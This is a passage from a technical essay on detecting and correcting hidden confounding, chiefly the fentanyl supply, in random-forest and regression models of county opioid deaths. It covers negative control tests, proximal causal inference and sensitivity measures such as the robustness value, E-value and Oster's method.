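| Cancer or heart deaths | Yes, for poverty, smoking and disability | Hardly | Testing for differences in general health when the exposure is a drug law |
| Fentanyl's share of seizures | Unlikely for smoking or car ownership, likely for drug laws | Yes | Testing for a link with the fentanyl supply |
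| Overdose deaths before fentanyl | Yes, for stable features | No | Comparing a feature's association with deaths before and after |

### An unintended control

Black and colleagues came close to running a negative control test when they fitted a companion forest for deaths that did not involve drugs. Community features accounted for 16.5 percent of importance in that forest and 27.9 percent in the forest for opioid deaths. The 11.4-point difference may not be the part of the community's role that is specific to opioids.

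However, the shares in each model add up to 100 percent, so a group's share falls whenever another feature becomes more important. In the non-drug model, cancer diagnoses accounted for 22.0 percent of the importance, age for 17.9 percent and cardiovascular diagnoses for 4.0 percent. The other features shared the remaining 56.1 percent, and the community features had 29.4 percent of that remainder.

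The same calculation can only be approximate for opioid deaths. Age had 7.3 percent of the importance, but cancer and cardiovascular diagnoses were not on the list of leading features, so we know only that each had at most about 2.2 percent. Without those three features, the community features had between 30 and 32 percent of the remaining importance, compared with 29.4 percent in the non-drug model, so nearly all of the difference disappears. Retraining both forests without the three features might give different figures, but the published shares are not evidence that community features matter more for opioid deaths.

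The example county model has the same problem. In a model of N, X has all of the importance because Z has none. Suppose N also depends on a recorded feature W, such as the number of samples the laboratory tests, and W's permutation importance is nine times that of X. X's share of the importance then drops from 100 to 10 percent, although the slope of N on X is still 0.8 and the confounding is unchanged.

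Non-drug deaths also fail both conditions. Excessive drinking, one of the two highest-scoring community features in the non-drug model, plausibly causes these deaths, and fentanyl by definition does not. So even if the importance scores had been on a common scale, they would not have shown whether the community features were proxies for the drug supply.

### A procedure for forests

A forest brings two complications that a study of one vaccine doesn't have. It has many features to test, and its importance scores have no sign and no common scale across outcomes. The following procedure deals with both:

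1. Name the suspected confounder, choose the control outcome, and write down which features cannot affect it.
2. Train a new forest to predict the control outcome from the same features.
3. Estimate each feature's association with the control outcome, given the other features.
4. Correct for the number of features tested.
5. Work out how large a bias the test could have missed.

The first step should come before anyone looks at the ranking for deaths. Otherwise a researcher who likes a feature can keep trying controls until one shows no sign of confounding. *Pragmatic considerations for negative control outcome studies to guide non-randomized comparative analyses* (Levintow, Nielson and colleagues, 2023) recommends running the control study before the main one. It describes two such studies, one of osteoporosis drugs and one of cholesterol-lowering drugs, whose results guided the decision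 on whether to run the main comparison. Bots and colleagues also advise researchers to state beforehand the direction of bias they expect and what they will count as a null result.

Training the new forest shows whether the features jointly predict the control outcome. The test set must hold out whole states, because the available seizure share is a state figure, and a forest trained on some Ohio counties could repeat Ohio's figure for the others. If the forest predicts poorly in the held-out states, either the features are at most weakly related to fentanyl or there are too few data to show the relationship.

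The third step needs a better method than permutation importance, one that uses two more forests for each feature. To test car ownership, one forest predicts the seizure share from all features except car ownership, and the other predicts car ownership from those same features. The researcher subtracts each forest's predictions from the actual values to get residuals, then calculates the slope of the seizure-share residuals on the car-ownership residuals. This slope has a sign, a unit and a standard error. In the example county model, it is 0.8 for X and 0 for Z. The same calculation with deaths as the outcome gives 1.6 for X and 1 for Z, so the researcher can compare the two slopes for each feature.

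Groups of similar proxies need a joint test here too. If a table contained ten features like X, each equal to U plus its own noise, the slope on each would be only about 0.1 given the other nine, and each might pass the test. The average of the ten would have a slope of 0.98. County tables often contain several measures of hardship, and a researcher who tested them one at a time could fail to flag any of them.

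The fourth step is necessary because a test at the usual 5 percent level flags one harmless feature in twenty. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 49 percent with the 13 features that Deas and colleagues used and 72 percent with the 25 that Tiruwa and colleagues used. Holm's correction compares the smallest of 13 p-values with 0.05/13, the next with 0.05/12, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

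*Electronic health record phenotype choice and real-world outcome estimates* compared three ways to identify breast cancer patients in medical records, and included 18 tests with hip fractures and appendicitis as control outcomes. Four tests had p-values below 0.05, but none remained significant after Holm's correction. The researchers warn against reading this as evidence that bias was absent. Correcting for multiple tests helps prevent false flags but also makes real confounding easier to miss, and missing a proxy is usually the worse mistake here. It therefore makes sense to report every slope with its confidence interval, not only the list of features that failed.

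In the example county model, a unit of fentanyl adds 2 to deaths and 1 to N, so the bias in the deaths model is twice the slope on N. With 50 independent states and a noise variance of 1 in N, the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a slope of about 0.47, which corresponds to a bias of 0.93. Holm's correction for 13 features sets a stricter threshold for the smallest p-value, which raises the detectable slope to about 0.59 and the corresponding bias to 1.18. The test would almost certainly catch X, but it could miss a weaker proxy whose spurious association with deaths was as large as the entire real effect of Z. The test would have less power on real data, because neighboring states resemble each other and so are not independent.

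### False flags and missed proxies

Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) argue in *Negative controls* that negative control tests may lack both specificity and sensitivity, so they can flag features that are not confounded and miss confounding in others.

Data selection can cause false flags. Suppose a researcher drops every county with a below-average death rate, a cruder version of what happens when the CDC hides small counts. A county with little fentanyl then stays in the data only if something else, such as a high Z, pushed its death rate up. Z and fentanyl are therefore negatively correlated among the remaining counties, and the slope of N on Z is about −0.24 instead of 0. The test would flag Z, the real cause, although nothing confounds it in the full set of counties.

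A proxy can pass the test when two biases cancel. If counties with a high X had more fentanyl but also had laboratories that often failed to identify it, N might show no association with X. A proxy can also pass because its association with the control outcome is too weak to detect. If laboratories detected only a tenth of the fentanyl, the slope of N on X would be 0.08, while the bias in the deaths model would still be 1.6. Penning de Vries and Groenwold point out that researchers who calculate the power of a control test usually ignore how the bias in the control outcome relates to the bias in the main result. A study can have high power to detect a small association with the control outcome and still miss a serious bias in the main result.

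Schuemie doubts that anyone can know whether a control shares the right confounders. OHDSI, the health data research network for which he wrote, instead uses 50 to 100 controls and assumes that together they represent many kinds of bias. It judges new estimates against the spread of the controls' estimates, rather than making the usual assumption that a feature with no effect will show an association near zero. If drugs known to be harmless typically appear to raise a risk by 20 percent, the same apparent increase for a new drug is little evidence of harm.

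This approach suits drug safety research, where thousands of diagnoses are available as controls. It would probably fail for fentanyl, because fractures, appendicitis and ingrown nails have little to do with the local drug supply, and even a hundred such outcomes would miss the most important bias. For opioid deaths, one or two controls chosen for their link with fentanyl seem better than a large collection. *Data-driven Automated Negative Control Estimation (DANCE)* (2022) offers a way to search for controls and validate them with data, but Bots and colleagues still consider the assumption of shared confounding unverifiable.

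Few researchers discuss that assumption. *The State of Use and Utility of Negative Controls in Pharmacoepidemiologic Studies* (Bots et al., 2024) reviewed 184 drug studies, 81 percent of which used negative controls to detect bias. Of the 184, 43.5 percent did not specify which type of bias they were addressing, and only 4.3 percent, about eight studies, explained why the control should share it.

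### No test yet on an opioid model

No published study appears to have run a negative control test on the features of an opioid-death model. Bachhuber and colleagues applied such a test to a law, and Black and colleagues compared importance shares between two outcomes but did not treat the second as a control.

The closest method for forests is in *Causal Survival Forests with Negative Controls* (2026), which builds negative controls into the training of a random forest to remove hidden confounding from the estimated effect of a treatment. It doesn't screen a long list of features, because it requires a treatment chosen in advance, a control outcome and a control exposure. The importance ranges of Donnelly and colleagues cover every feature and need no control outcome. In tests with random forests on four data sets, the ranges contained the true importance more than the targeted 80 percent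 of the time, even though the true model depended on unobserved variables. But because forests are so flexible, the ranges were wider than those from small decision trees, and a wide range often cannot separate a proxy from a cause.

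## Correcting an estimate with two proxies of the same confounder

If a feature fails the negative control test, at least part of its association with deaths is probably due to fentanyl. Researchers can subtract that part if they know the ratio of fentanyl's effect on deaths to its effect on the control outcome. They can estimate this ratio using a second proxy for fentanyl.

### Subtracting the control slope

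In the example county model, one unit of fentanyl adds 2 to deaths and 1 to N, the amount of fentanyl that police laboratories find, so the ratio is 2. The correction is:

corrected effect of X = slope of deaths on X − ratio × slope of N on X

For the pure proxy, the correction gives 1.6 − 2 × 0.8 = 0. If X has a real effect of 1, the slope of deaths on X is 2.6 and the correction gives 2.6 − 1.6 = 1. Both estimates are correct, but the detection test flags X in both cases.

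Difference-in-differences, a standard method in policy research, assumes a ratio of 1. Its control outcome is usually the same outcome measured before a policy began, and researchers subtract the earlier gap between two groups from the later one. In the example county model, assuming a ratio of 1 leaves a false effect of 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8.

The choice of ratio can change a study's conclusion. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) describes older people who got a flu shot and had 0.82 times the usual risk of hospitalization for flu, but also 0.83 times the usual risk of hospitalization for injuries, which a flu shot can't prevent. With a ratio of 1 on the logarithmic scale, the corrected figure is 0.82/0.83, or 0.99, and the benefit nearly disappears. If healthy habits affect flu half as strongly as injuries, the ratio is 0.5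 and the corrected figure is 0.90.

Subtraction also adds the control's sampling error to the result. *CYP2D6 Metabolizer Phenotype and New Persistent Opioid Use After Spine Surgery* found an odds ratio near 1.5 for lasting opioid use among patients with one genetic variant. The control outcome, lasting use of a type of stomach-acid drug, had an odds ratio of 1.88, but this estimate was based on only 60 cases. The researchers did not use the control to correct their result. Assuming a ratio of 1 and independent errors, the corrected odds ratio would have been about 0.8, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 2.1.

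Noise in N flattens the slope of deaths on N, so that slope is a poor estimate of the ratio. If the noise has a variance of 1, the slope is 1 instead of 2, and the correction again leaves a false effect of 0.8. The 0.16 deaths per percentage point that Zoorob and colleagues estimated for the seizure share would have the same weakness if used as the ratio.

More data on the same three variables would not help. *A confounding bridge approach for double negative control inference on causal effects* shows that, even in a simple linear model, data on a feature, an outcome and one control outcome are not enough to determine whether the feature's effect on the outcome is positive or negative. In the example county model, ratios of 1, 2 and 3 fit the data on X, N and deaths equally well, but they give corrected effects of 0.8, 0 and −0.8, respectively.

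Penning de Vries and Groenwold prove that one control can still show the direction of the bias if there is a single confounder and nothing else links the control to the feature or to deaths. The covariance of N with deaths divided by its covariance with X is 2, which is above the slope of 1.6, so the slope is too high.

The control outcome calibration approach tries to avoid the ratio. If researchers knew how many deaths each county would have had with X at zero, they could use that number in place of the confounder. They don't know it, so they try different values for the effect of X, subtract the implied effect from each county's deaths, and keep the value at which N no longer depends on X after adjusting for the remaining deaths.

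The approach fails if deaths also vary for reasons unrelated to the confounder. Penning de Vries and Groenwold show that ordinary random error in the outcome is enough to bias the result. In the example county model, the approach estimates the effect of X at −2 after adjusting for Z, so X appears to save lives even though it is a pure proxy. The approach is a poor fit for overdose data because county death rates contain a lot of random variation.

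### How a second proxy supplies the ratio

The second proxy must be a negative control exposure. In the flu example, Shi and colleagues suggest using annual wellness visits, which reflect healthy habits but are unlikely to prevent a flu hospitalization. Among people with the same vaccination status, any association between visits and either kind of hospitalization should therefore come from those habits. Dividing one association by the other gives the ratio.

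To try this in the example county model, we add a new column, W = U + noise, where the noise has variance 1 and is unrelated to anything else. We then fit two linear models with X and W as features, one to predict deaths and one to predict N.

| Outcome | Coefficient on X | Coefficient on W |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.333 | 0.333 |
| N | 0.667 | 0.167 |

W affects neither outcome, so both of its coefficients come from fentanyl, and dividing them gives the ratio, 0.333/0.167 = 2. The corrected effect of X is 1.333 − 2 × 0.667 = 0. If X had a real effect of 1, its coefficient for deaths would be 2.333, and the corrected effect would be 2.333 − 2 × 0.667 = 1.

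The noise in N and W does not bias this result, although it makes the estimate less precise. If N also had a noise variance of 1 and we simply added both columns to the deaths model as ordinary features, the coefficient on X would fall only to 1.14. (The economist Christopher Ruhm's multiple-proxy method also combines several noisy measures, but for a different purpose.)

### The confounding bridge

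The subtraction above assumes straight-line relationships. The general method replaces the ratio with a confounding bridge, a function of the control outcome and the feature. At any level of the hidden confounder, the function must have the same average as deaths. In the example county model, the bridge is 2N plus the real effect of X times X. An analyst can find and use a bridge without observing the confounder:

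1. Find a function of N and X whose average matches average deaths at every combination of X and W.
2. Set X to one value in every county, average the function over all counties, and repeat for other values of X.

The difference between those averages is the effect of X. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016) showed that two proxies can identify an effect without assuming a particular shape for the relationships. Kuroki and Pearl had shown in 2014 that two proxies can identify an effect when the variables are jointly normal.

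*An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (2020) developed the idea into a framework now called proximal causal inference. The framework assumes that recorded variables are at best proxies for the real confounders. According to *Semiparametric proximal causal inference* (2020), the analyst must sort these variables into common causes of the exposure and outcome, proxies on the exposure's side (like W), and those on the outcome's side (like N).

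The assumptions are demanding. X and W must not affect N, and W must not affect deaths except through X. Apart from that path, only the hidden confounder and the recorded common causes may link W to N or to deaths. Both proxies must also vary enough with the confounder to track it, a condition called completeness. If the confounder has three levels, for example, each proxy needs at least three.

Two measures from the same source can easily violate the second assumption. If N and W both come from police records and their errors have a covariance of 0.5, the corrected effect of the pure proxy is 1.14 instead of 0.

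The method works best where timing or biology rules out the effects it assumes are absent. *A confounding bridge approach* applies it to fine-particle air pollution and daily deaths. Future pollution cannot cause today's deaths, so it can serve as the control exposure, and Shi and colleagues report that a past health outcome served as the control outcome. The standard analysis gave a significant effect of pollution on deaths, but the correction moved the estimate toward zero.

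*Proximal Causal Inference for Modified Treatment Policies* (2025) studies whether antibodies that neutralize the coronavirus prevent COVID-19. The control exposure is the level of antibodies that merely bind to the virus, which the researchers assume can affect illness only through the neutralizing ones. The control outcome is respiratory illness in people who tested negative for the virus. *Proximal Learning for Trials With External Controls* (2026) applies the framework to HIV prevention trials that take their comparison group from outside the trial.

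### Candidates for a control exposure in opioid data

No published study appears to have used double negative controls on overdose deaths. The seizure share could serve as the control outcome for some features, as in the detection test. A control exposure is harder to find, and *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) describes this difficulty as general. The table lists some candidates and their problems, which are judgments from background knowledge.

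| Candidate | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Smoking, hypertension or disability | Reflects poor health, which can affect deaths without fentanyl |
| Unemployment or lack of a vehicle | May affect deaths directly |
| Asian or total minority share | Changes the county death rate directly, because groups have different death rates |
| Overdoses in socially connected counties | May influence local drug use |
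| Next year's seizure share | This year's deaths may change next year's policing |
| Seizure share in neighboring states | May share regional causes of death with the county |

None of the leading features is a good candidate for the control exposure, which must have no link to deaths except through the confounder and the feature under study. Guo and colleagues interpret minority share as a marker of geographic exposure, but they cite an estimate that differences in that exposure accounted for only roughly 40 percent of the extra growth in Black opioid deaths, relative to White deaths, from 2010 to 2020. Most of the extra growth must then have come from something else, so minority share could be linked to deaths in other ways.

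Overdoses in connected counties are not a valid control exposure if they affect deaths in the county being studied. *Measuring Network Dynamics of Opioid Overdose Deaths in the United States* (2024) models such influence between counties whose residents have social ties, while adjusting for state fentanyl seizures. *Spatiotemporal Proximal Causal Inference under Hidden Confounding and Interference* (2026) extends proximal causal inference to places that affect one another, but it still needs valid proxies.

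The seizure share in neighboring states seems the best of these. Separate police forces and laboratories produce it, and their reports cannot themselves cause deaths. But the same trafficking routes may carry methamphetamine, which causes deaths of its own. The share is also only a state-level figure, a limitation that *Projected Effects of Naloxone and Buprenorphine Scale-Up on Opioid Overdose Mortality* (2026), a study of six Pennsylvania counties, reports for its fentanyl data.

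### Weak proxies and a second confounder

With only 50 states, even a valid pair of proxies may be too weak for a reliable correction. If N has a noise variance of 1 in the example county model, the coefficient of N on W is 0.167, with a standard error of about 0.14. The correction divides by this coefficient, so a small sampling error can greatly change the result or reverse its sign. The coefficient would be three times its standard error only with more than 300 independent places.

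Ordinary confidence intervals can hide this problem. Wang, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies*, tested 95 percent bands for a treatment's effect across the range of outcomes. A baseline method's bands contained the true effect only 68 to 89 percent of the time. Their own bands contained it at least 99.8 percent of the time and were about 20 percent wider than ideal ones. Wider bands reflect the uncertainty more accurately, but they don't make a weak proxy informative.

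Wrongly assuming that a proxy is valid also causes a larger error when the proxy is weak. If W has a direct effect of 0.1 on deaths, the estimated ratio rises from 2 to 2.6, and the corrected effect of X becomes −0.4. If the noise in W has a variance of 4 instead of 1, the same direct effect gives a corrected effect of −1.6, an error as large as the original bias but in the opposite direction. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) derives a general formula in which the bias from an invalid proxy also depends on the strength of the proxies.

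A second hidden confounder can make the corrected estimate less accurate than the uncorrected one. Suppose that counties with a high X have more fentanyl (U) and better emergency care (V), so that X = U + V + noise and Y = 2U − V + Z + noise. V has a variance of 1 and is independent of U. X still has no effect, and its uncorrected slope is 0.44 because the two biases partly cancel. Correcting with N and W, which are proxies only for fentanyl, gives −0.8. The analyst would also need proxies for emergency care, and each would have to meet the same conditions.

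In simulations by Penning de Vries and Groenwold, the double-control method was sometimes considerably more biased than an analysis that ignored hidden confounding. They cite another study in which the unadjusted estimate was consistently less biased than the double-control estimate. *A proxy-based approach for unmeasured confounding in electronic health records research* (2025) reported better results for proximal inference, which came closest to matching the paper's own method. Under one kind of modeling error, both were notably less biased than the other methods tested. Each result depends on which assumptions the simulation violates, and nobody knows which ones real overdose data would violate.

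### Machine-learning versions

With machine learning, analysts don't have to specify the shape of each relationship, but they still have to choose the proxies. *ProximalFM* (2026), which estimates how the effect of a yes-or-no treatment varies, still assigns the recorded variables to the same three roles.

*Causal Survival Forests with Negative Controls* uses the negative controls as proxies for the confounder and estimates bridge functions from them. It uses these functions to calculate how much of each patient's treatment and survival remains unexplained, then trains a forest on those residuals. In simulations covering 264 settings, competing methods were also given the proxies, but as ordinary features. Adding the bridge functions to an otherwise unchanged forest reduced the average error in the estimated effect on survival time by 35 percent.

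The evidence from real patients is less clear. The researchers studied tacrolimus, a drug that prevents organ rejection, combined with drugs known to make it more toxic to the kidneys. An ordinary causal forest estimated that the combination raised the share of patients with kidney injury after a week by 12 percentage points. A forest that used negative controls estimated 24 points. Neither forest found a clear effect for added drugs that lack this interaction. The harm is well documented, but its true size in these patients is unknown, so the larger estimate is not necessarily more accurate.

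They also reanalyzed an HIV trial. The estimated benefit of adding a second drug peaked at about 6 extra days of survival with negative controls and 14 without them. But the trial assigned treatments at random, so there should have been little confounding to remove, and the gap may reflect noise. The researchers call the comparison exploratory.

Guo and colleagues used double machine learning to study the Social Vulnerability Index, a federal ranking of counties based on census measures. The method relates the residuals of two models, as in the negative control test for forests. Despite its name, it does not use double negative controls. They estimated that death rates were 19 to 24 percent higher at the 75th percentile of vulnerability than at the 25th. They could not adjust for fentanyl, so the difference may not be a causal effect.

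### A range instead of a single ratio

If no control exposure is credible, an analyst can still use one control outcome with a range of plausible ratios. With ratios from 1 to 3 in the example county model, the corrected effect of the pure proxy lies between −0.8 and 0.8. If X has a real effect of 1, the range is 0.2 to 1.8, which excludes zero.

Pan (2026), in *Identifiability and partial identification under spatial confounding in additive risk models*, develops this idea for disease counts in small areas and applies it to childhood respiratory deaths in England. The method combines the range with a second limit on the bias. To set this limit, the analyst adds a benchmark to the model, a recorded variable that clusters geographically much as the hidden confounder does, and assumes that the remaining bias is at most a chosen multiple of the resulting shift in the estimate. If the benchmark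 and the control outcome contradict each other, the method can return an empty interval, and Pan advises against reporting a direction for the effect.

This approach suits opioid data better than a precise correction based on a doubtful control exposure. The range of ratios would have to come from outside the county table, for example from studies of how often people die after using fentanyl and how reliably police laboratories detect it.

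## Sensitivity analysis for omitted variables

All of these corrections need at least one recorded variable that tracks fentanyl, and most county tables have none. Researchers can still use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strongly an omitted confounder would have to be related to both a feature and deaths to produce the whole association between the two. The method goes back at least to a 1959 paper on smoking and lung cancer, but it is still uncommon in some fields. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) reviewed 64 political science papers from 2017 that drew causal conclusions without a randomized experiment and found that only four included a formal sensitivity analysis.

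The available methods measure the strength of a confounder in different ways, but when researchers apply them to the top of an importance ranking, they can all make a close proxy for a powerful cause look more robust than a real cause of moderate strength.

### The omitted-variable bias formula

Suppose the full linear model of deaths is

Y = τX + βZ + γU + noise

where τ is the effect of X that the researcher wants to know. If the table lacks U, the researcher can only fit Y on X and Z. To see what slope this gives for X, subtract from X, U and Y whatever Z predicts about them, and call the remainders X\*, U\* and Y\*. The slope on X is the covariance of X\* and Y\* divided by the variance of X\*. Since Y\* = τX\* + γU\* + noise,

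slope without U = τ + γ × cov(X\*, U\*) / var(X\*)

The last term is the omitted-variable bias. Cinelli and Hazlett summarize it as the confounder's "impact times its imbalance". The impact, γ, is how much deaths differ per unit of fentanyl among counties with the same X and Z. The imbalance is how much more fentanyl counties have for each extra unit of X. In the example county model, the impact is 2 and the imbalance is 0.8, so the bias is 1.6. The true effect of X is 0, so the whole slope on X is bias. Fentanyl has no imbalance with respect to Z, so the slope of 1 on Z is correct.

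This version is awkward to use because a "unit of fentanyl supply" has no agreed meaning. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore rewrite the formula using partial R², the share of the variance left over by the other variables that one variable explains:

size of bias = √[R²(Y) × R²(X) / (1 − R²(X))] × SD of Y left over by X and Z / SD of X left over by Z

Here R²(X) is the share of the leftover variance in X that the confounder explains, and R²(Y) is the share it explains of the variance in deaths left over after X and Z. U explains 1/1.25, or 80 percent, of the leftover variance in X. The deaths model without U has an error variance of 1.8, and U accounts for 0.8 of that 1.8, or 44 percent. The square root is then √(0.444 × 0.8/0.2) = 1.33, the ratio of standard deviations is √(1.8/1.25) = 1.2, and their product is again 1.6.

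R²(Y) can multiply the bias by at most 1, whereas the term with R²(X) grows without limit as the confounder gets closer to explaining all of the feature. The formula is exact for a single confounder with a linear effect. For several confounders acting together, including nonlinear ones, it gives an upper limit on the bias.

### The robustness value

Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value summarizes the formula in one number. It is the partial R² that a confounder would need with both the feature and the outcome to reduce the estimate to zero:

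robustness value = ½ × [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²], where f² = partial R² / (1 − partial R²)

This formula uses the feature's own partial R² with the outcome. Z alone leaves a variance of 5 in deaths unexplained, and adding X reduces it to 1.8, so X has a partial R² of 3.2/5 = 0.64. X alone leaves 2.8 unexplained, and adding Z reduces it to 1.8, so Z has a partial R² of 1/2.8 = 0.357.

| Feature | True effect | Estimated slope | Partial R² with deaths | Robustness value |
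|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (proxy) | 0 | 1.6 | 0.64 | 71% |
| Z (real cause) | 1 | 1 | 0.357 | 52% |

The slope on the proxy, X, has a robustness value of 71 percent, which means that an omitted variable explaining less than 71 percent of the residual variance in both X and deaths could not account for it. The robustness value for the real cause, Z, is 52 percent. A researcher who judged how believable an effect is by its robustness value would therefore trust the proxy more than the real cause.

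The reason is that the robustness value depends only on how strongly the feature predicts deaths, and a good proxy predicts them strongly. U explains 44 percent of the remaining variance in deaths, well under 71 percent, but it makes up for this by explaining 80 percent of X. A confounder that explains 80 percent of a feature would be extraordinary for most features. For a close proxy it is normal, since that is what makes the feature a close proxy. Adding noise to X shows the pattern:

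| Variance of the noise in X | Share of X that U explains | Slope of deaths on X (all bias) | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 1.6 | 71% |
| 1 | 50% | 1.0 | 55% |
| 4 | 20% | 0.4 | 35% |

The more closely X tracks fentanyl, the more robust its false effect appears. X would have the same robustness value, 71 percent, in the second set of counties, where fentanyl plays no role and X itself causes deaths, because the calculation uses only X, Z and Y. The value measures how strong a confounder would have to be to explain away the effect, but it does not show whether such a confounder exists.

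Knowing how strong a confounder would have to be is still useful when a researcher has reasons to rule out one that strong. Cinelli and Hazlett's main example is a study of Darfur, where people injured in attacks on their villages later held more favorable attitudes to peace. The robustness value is 13.9 percent, or 7.6 percent for a confounder that would only make the result statistically insignificant. Apart from targeting women for sexual violence, attackers mostly did not pick out individuals within a village, so it is hard to think of a trait that would explain 14 percent of the variation in who was injured. This argument depends on knowing how the attacks happened, and Cinelli and Hazlett refuse to set a general threshold for a good robustness value. They write that 15 percent would not obviously be good news in a poorly controlled study.

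County studies are closer to the poorly controlled case. The robustness value can be computed from a regression table, since f is the feature's t-value divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom. Suppose a regression on 975 counties and 25 features, the size of Tiruwa and colleagues' data set, gave lack of a vehicle a t-value of 5. Chance would produce a value that large less than once in a million tries, but the robustness value would be only 15 percent. More counties would increase the t-value without making the result more robust to a missing confounder. Fentanyl could plausibly explain 15 percent of the remaining variance in both lack of a vehicle and the outcome, given how much adjusting for it changed the estimates for Oregon.

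### The E-value

Medical researchers more often report risk ratios, and for these VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced the E-value. They begin with two numbers that describe a confounder. One, a, is the largest ratio by which it could multiply the risk of the outcome. The other, b, is the largest ratio by which some level of it is more common in one group than in the other. The confounder can then change the observed risk ratio by at most a factor of

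B = a × b / (a + b − 1)

In one study that did not adjust for smoking, infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as infants who were exclusively breastfed. If smoking made such deaths up to 4 times as likely and was twice as common among mothers who used formula, B would be 8/5 = 1.6, and the risk ratio adjusted for smoking would still be at least 3.9/1.6, or about 2.4.

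The E-value is the common value of a and b at which B equals the whole observed risk ratio (RR). Solving for it gives

E-value = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)]

which is 7.3 for a risk ratio of 3.9. The lower end of that study's confidence interval was 1.8, which has an E-value of 3.0. For a risk ratio below 1, the researcher inverts it first.

An association with a smaller p-value can also have a smaller E-value. Breastfeeding was associated with a risk ratio of 0.80 for childhood leukemia (p < 0.001) and an odds ratio of 0.5 for ovarian cancer in the mother (p = 0.006). The leukemia result is less likely to be due to chance, but a weaker confounder could explain it, because its E-value is only 1.8, compared with 3.4 for ovarian cancer.

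Guo and colleagues estimate that death rates are 19 to 24 percent higher in more vulnerable counties, for which the formula gives E-values of about 1.7 to 1.8. A confounder of that strength is easy to imagine, since the fentanyl death rate in the Midwest was almost twice that in the West in July 2022.

For continuous outcomes, VanderWeele and Ding also approximate the risk ratio as exp(0.91 × d), where d is the difference in the outcome, measured in standard deviations. For a one-unit difference in the example county model, the E-value is about 3.0 for X and 2.3 for Z, so the proxy again looks safer. VanderWeele and Ding note that twofold or threefold effects are not particularly common in medicine and social science, and that variables associated this strongly with both treatment and outcome are rarer still. By that standard, X would seem fairly robust to omitted variables.

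The E-value partly answers an older complaint about sensitivity analysis, that researchers can choose confounder strengths that make their own results look good. Researchers don't choose the E-value, because it is calculated from the risk ratio, but for the same reason it adds no information to the risk ratio. A larger E-value always accompanies a larger association, whatever produced the association. *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-value* (VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur, 2018) addresses the nature of this transformation, among other questions.

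VanderWeele and Ding respond to such worries by arguing that an E-value has to be read together with the study's design. Suppose two studies of breastfeeding both have an E-value of 2.5. One adjusts for education, income, occupation, home ownership and wealth, and the other only for whether the mother went to college. The first result is more robust, because an unmeasured confounder would have to be that strong beyond all five measures. This reply works well for breastfeeding, where the main likely confounders are known and often recorded, but it helps less in county data, where a long list of adjustments can still leave out the drug supply.

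Another objection is that journals will demand a large E-value as they once demanded a small p-value. VanderWeele and Ding reply that they propose no cut-off and that a small E-value is not evidence that an effect is absent. A confounder as strong as the E-value would not always explain the result away, because a rare one causes less bias than the worst case in the formula. The E-value also doesn't cover measurement error or selection, such as the missing death rates of small counties.

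### Coefficient stability

Economists often add control variables one group at a time and are reassured if the estimate barely changes. Oster (2019), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, shows why this can mislead. In her simulated example, education has no effect on wages, and two unrelated kinds of ability affect both. Without controls, the estimated effect of education is 0.202. Adding the important kind of ability lowers it to 0.002. Adding the unimportant kind instead lowers it only to 0.200. That looks stable, but this control explains about 1 percent of the variation in wages, so it could hardly have changed the estimate.

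Her remedy is to scale the movement in the estimate by the movement in R². In its simplest form, the formula is

adjusted effect = b₂ + (b₂ − b₁) × (Rmax − R₂) / (R₂ − R₁)

where b₁ and R₁ come from the model without the controls, b₂ and R₂ come from the model with them, and Rmax is the R² that the model would reach if nothing were missing. With the unimportant kind of ability as the control and an Rmax of 1, the adjusted effect is about −0.02, close to the true value of 0.

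The formula assumes that δ, the ratio of selection on unobserved variables to selection on observed ones, is 1. Roughly, this means the feature is as closely tied to the omitted variables' contribution to the outcome as to the recorded controls' contribution. Researchers also report the δ that would bring the effect to zero, and treat a value above 1 as a sign of robustness. Economists have applied the method to county economies and overdose deaths, among many other topics.

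In the example county model, the method does not detect that X is a proxy if Z is the only control. The slope on X is 1.6 with or without Z, so the adjusted effect is 1.6 for any Rmax. Z causes deaths, and including it raises R² from 0.53 to 0.70, but it is unrelated to X and provides no information about how X is related to fentanyl.

The method works much better if the control is a measure of fentanyl, even a very noisy one. Suppose the table also has N = U + noise, where the noise has a variance of 4. With Z in both models, adding N lowers the slope on X only from 1.6 to 1.52 and raises R² from 0.700 to 0.706. But the true Rmax is 0.833, so the formula multiplies the 0.08 drop in the slope by 20 and gives an adjusted effect of exactly 0.

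This success depends on knowing Rmax. Oster suggests using 1.3 times the R² of the model with controls, because at least 90 percent of the results in a sample of randomized studies would survive that standard. Here the rule gives an Rmax of 0.918 and an adjusted effect of −1.0. If X had a real effect of 1, the rule would give an Rmax above 1, which is impossible, and capping Rmax at 1 would give an adjusted effect of −1. The factor of 20 also multiplies any sampling error in the change in the slope.

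The choice of Rmax matters just as much. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of human ratings of language models, the δ needed to cancel the main trend falls from 35.9 to 2.7 as the assumed Rmax rises from 0.026 to 0.10. The researchers point out that individual votes are hard to predict, so even controlling fully for the prompts would leave most of the variation unexplained.

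### The dispute over Oster's assumptions

*The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (Masten and Poirier, 2022) shows that, for a given δ other than 1, the effect solves a cubic equation, which can have up to three solutions that fit the data equally well. Near δ = 1, some of these solutions become arbitrarily large, so an estimate can jump from positive to negative without passing through zero.

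Masten and Poirier show that the δ needed to make an effect exactly zero can be much larger in magnitude than the δ at which its sign can change. Their example is a study of 229 German towns and cities, which found that more people joined the Nazi Party where there were more clubs and associations. With an Rmax of 1, δ would have to be −32 for the effect to be exactly zero, so the result looks very robust. But a negative effect fits the data at a δ of 0.586. Masten and Poirier prove that the δ at which the sign can change is never above 1, so no result has a robust sign by the usual cut-off of 1.

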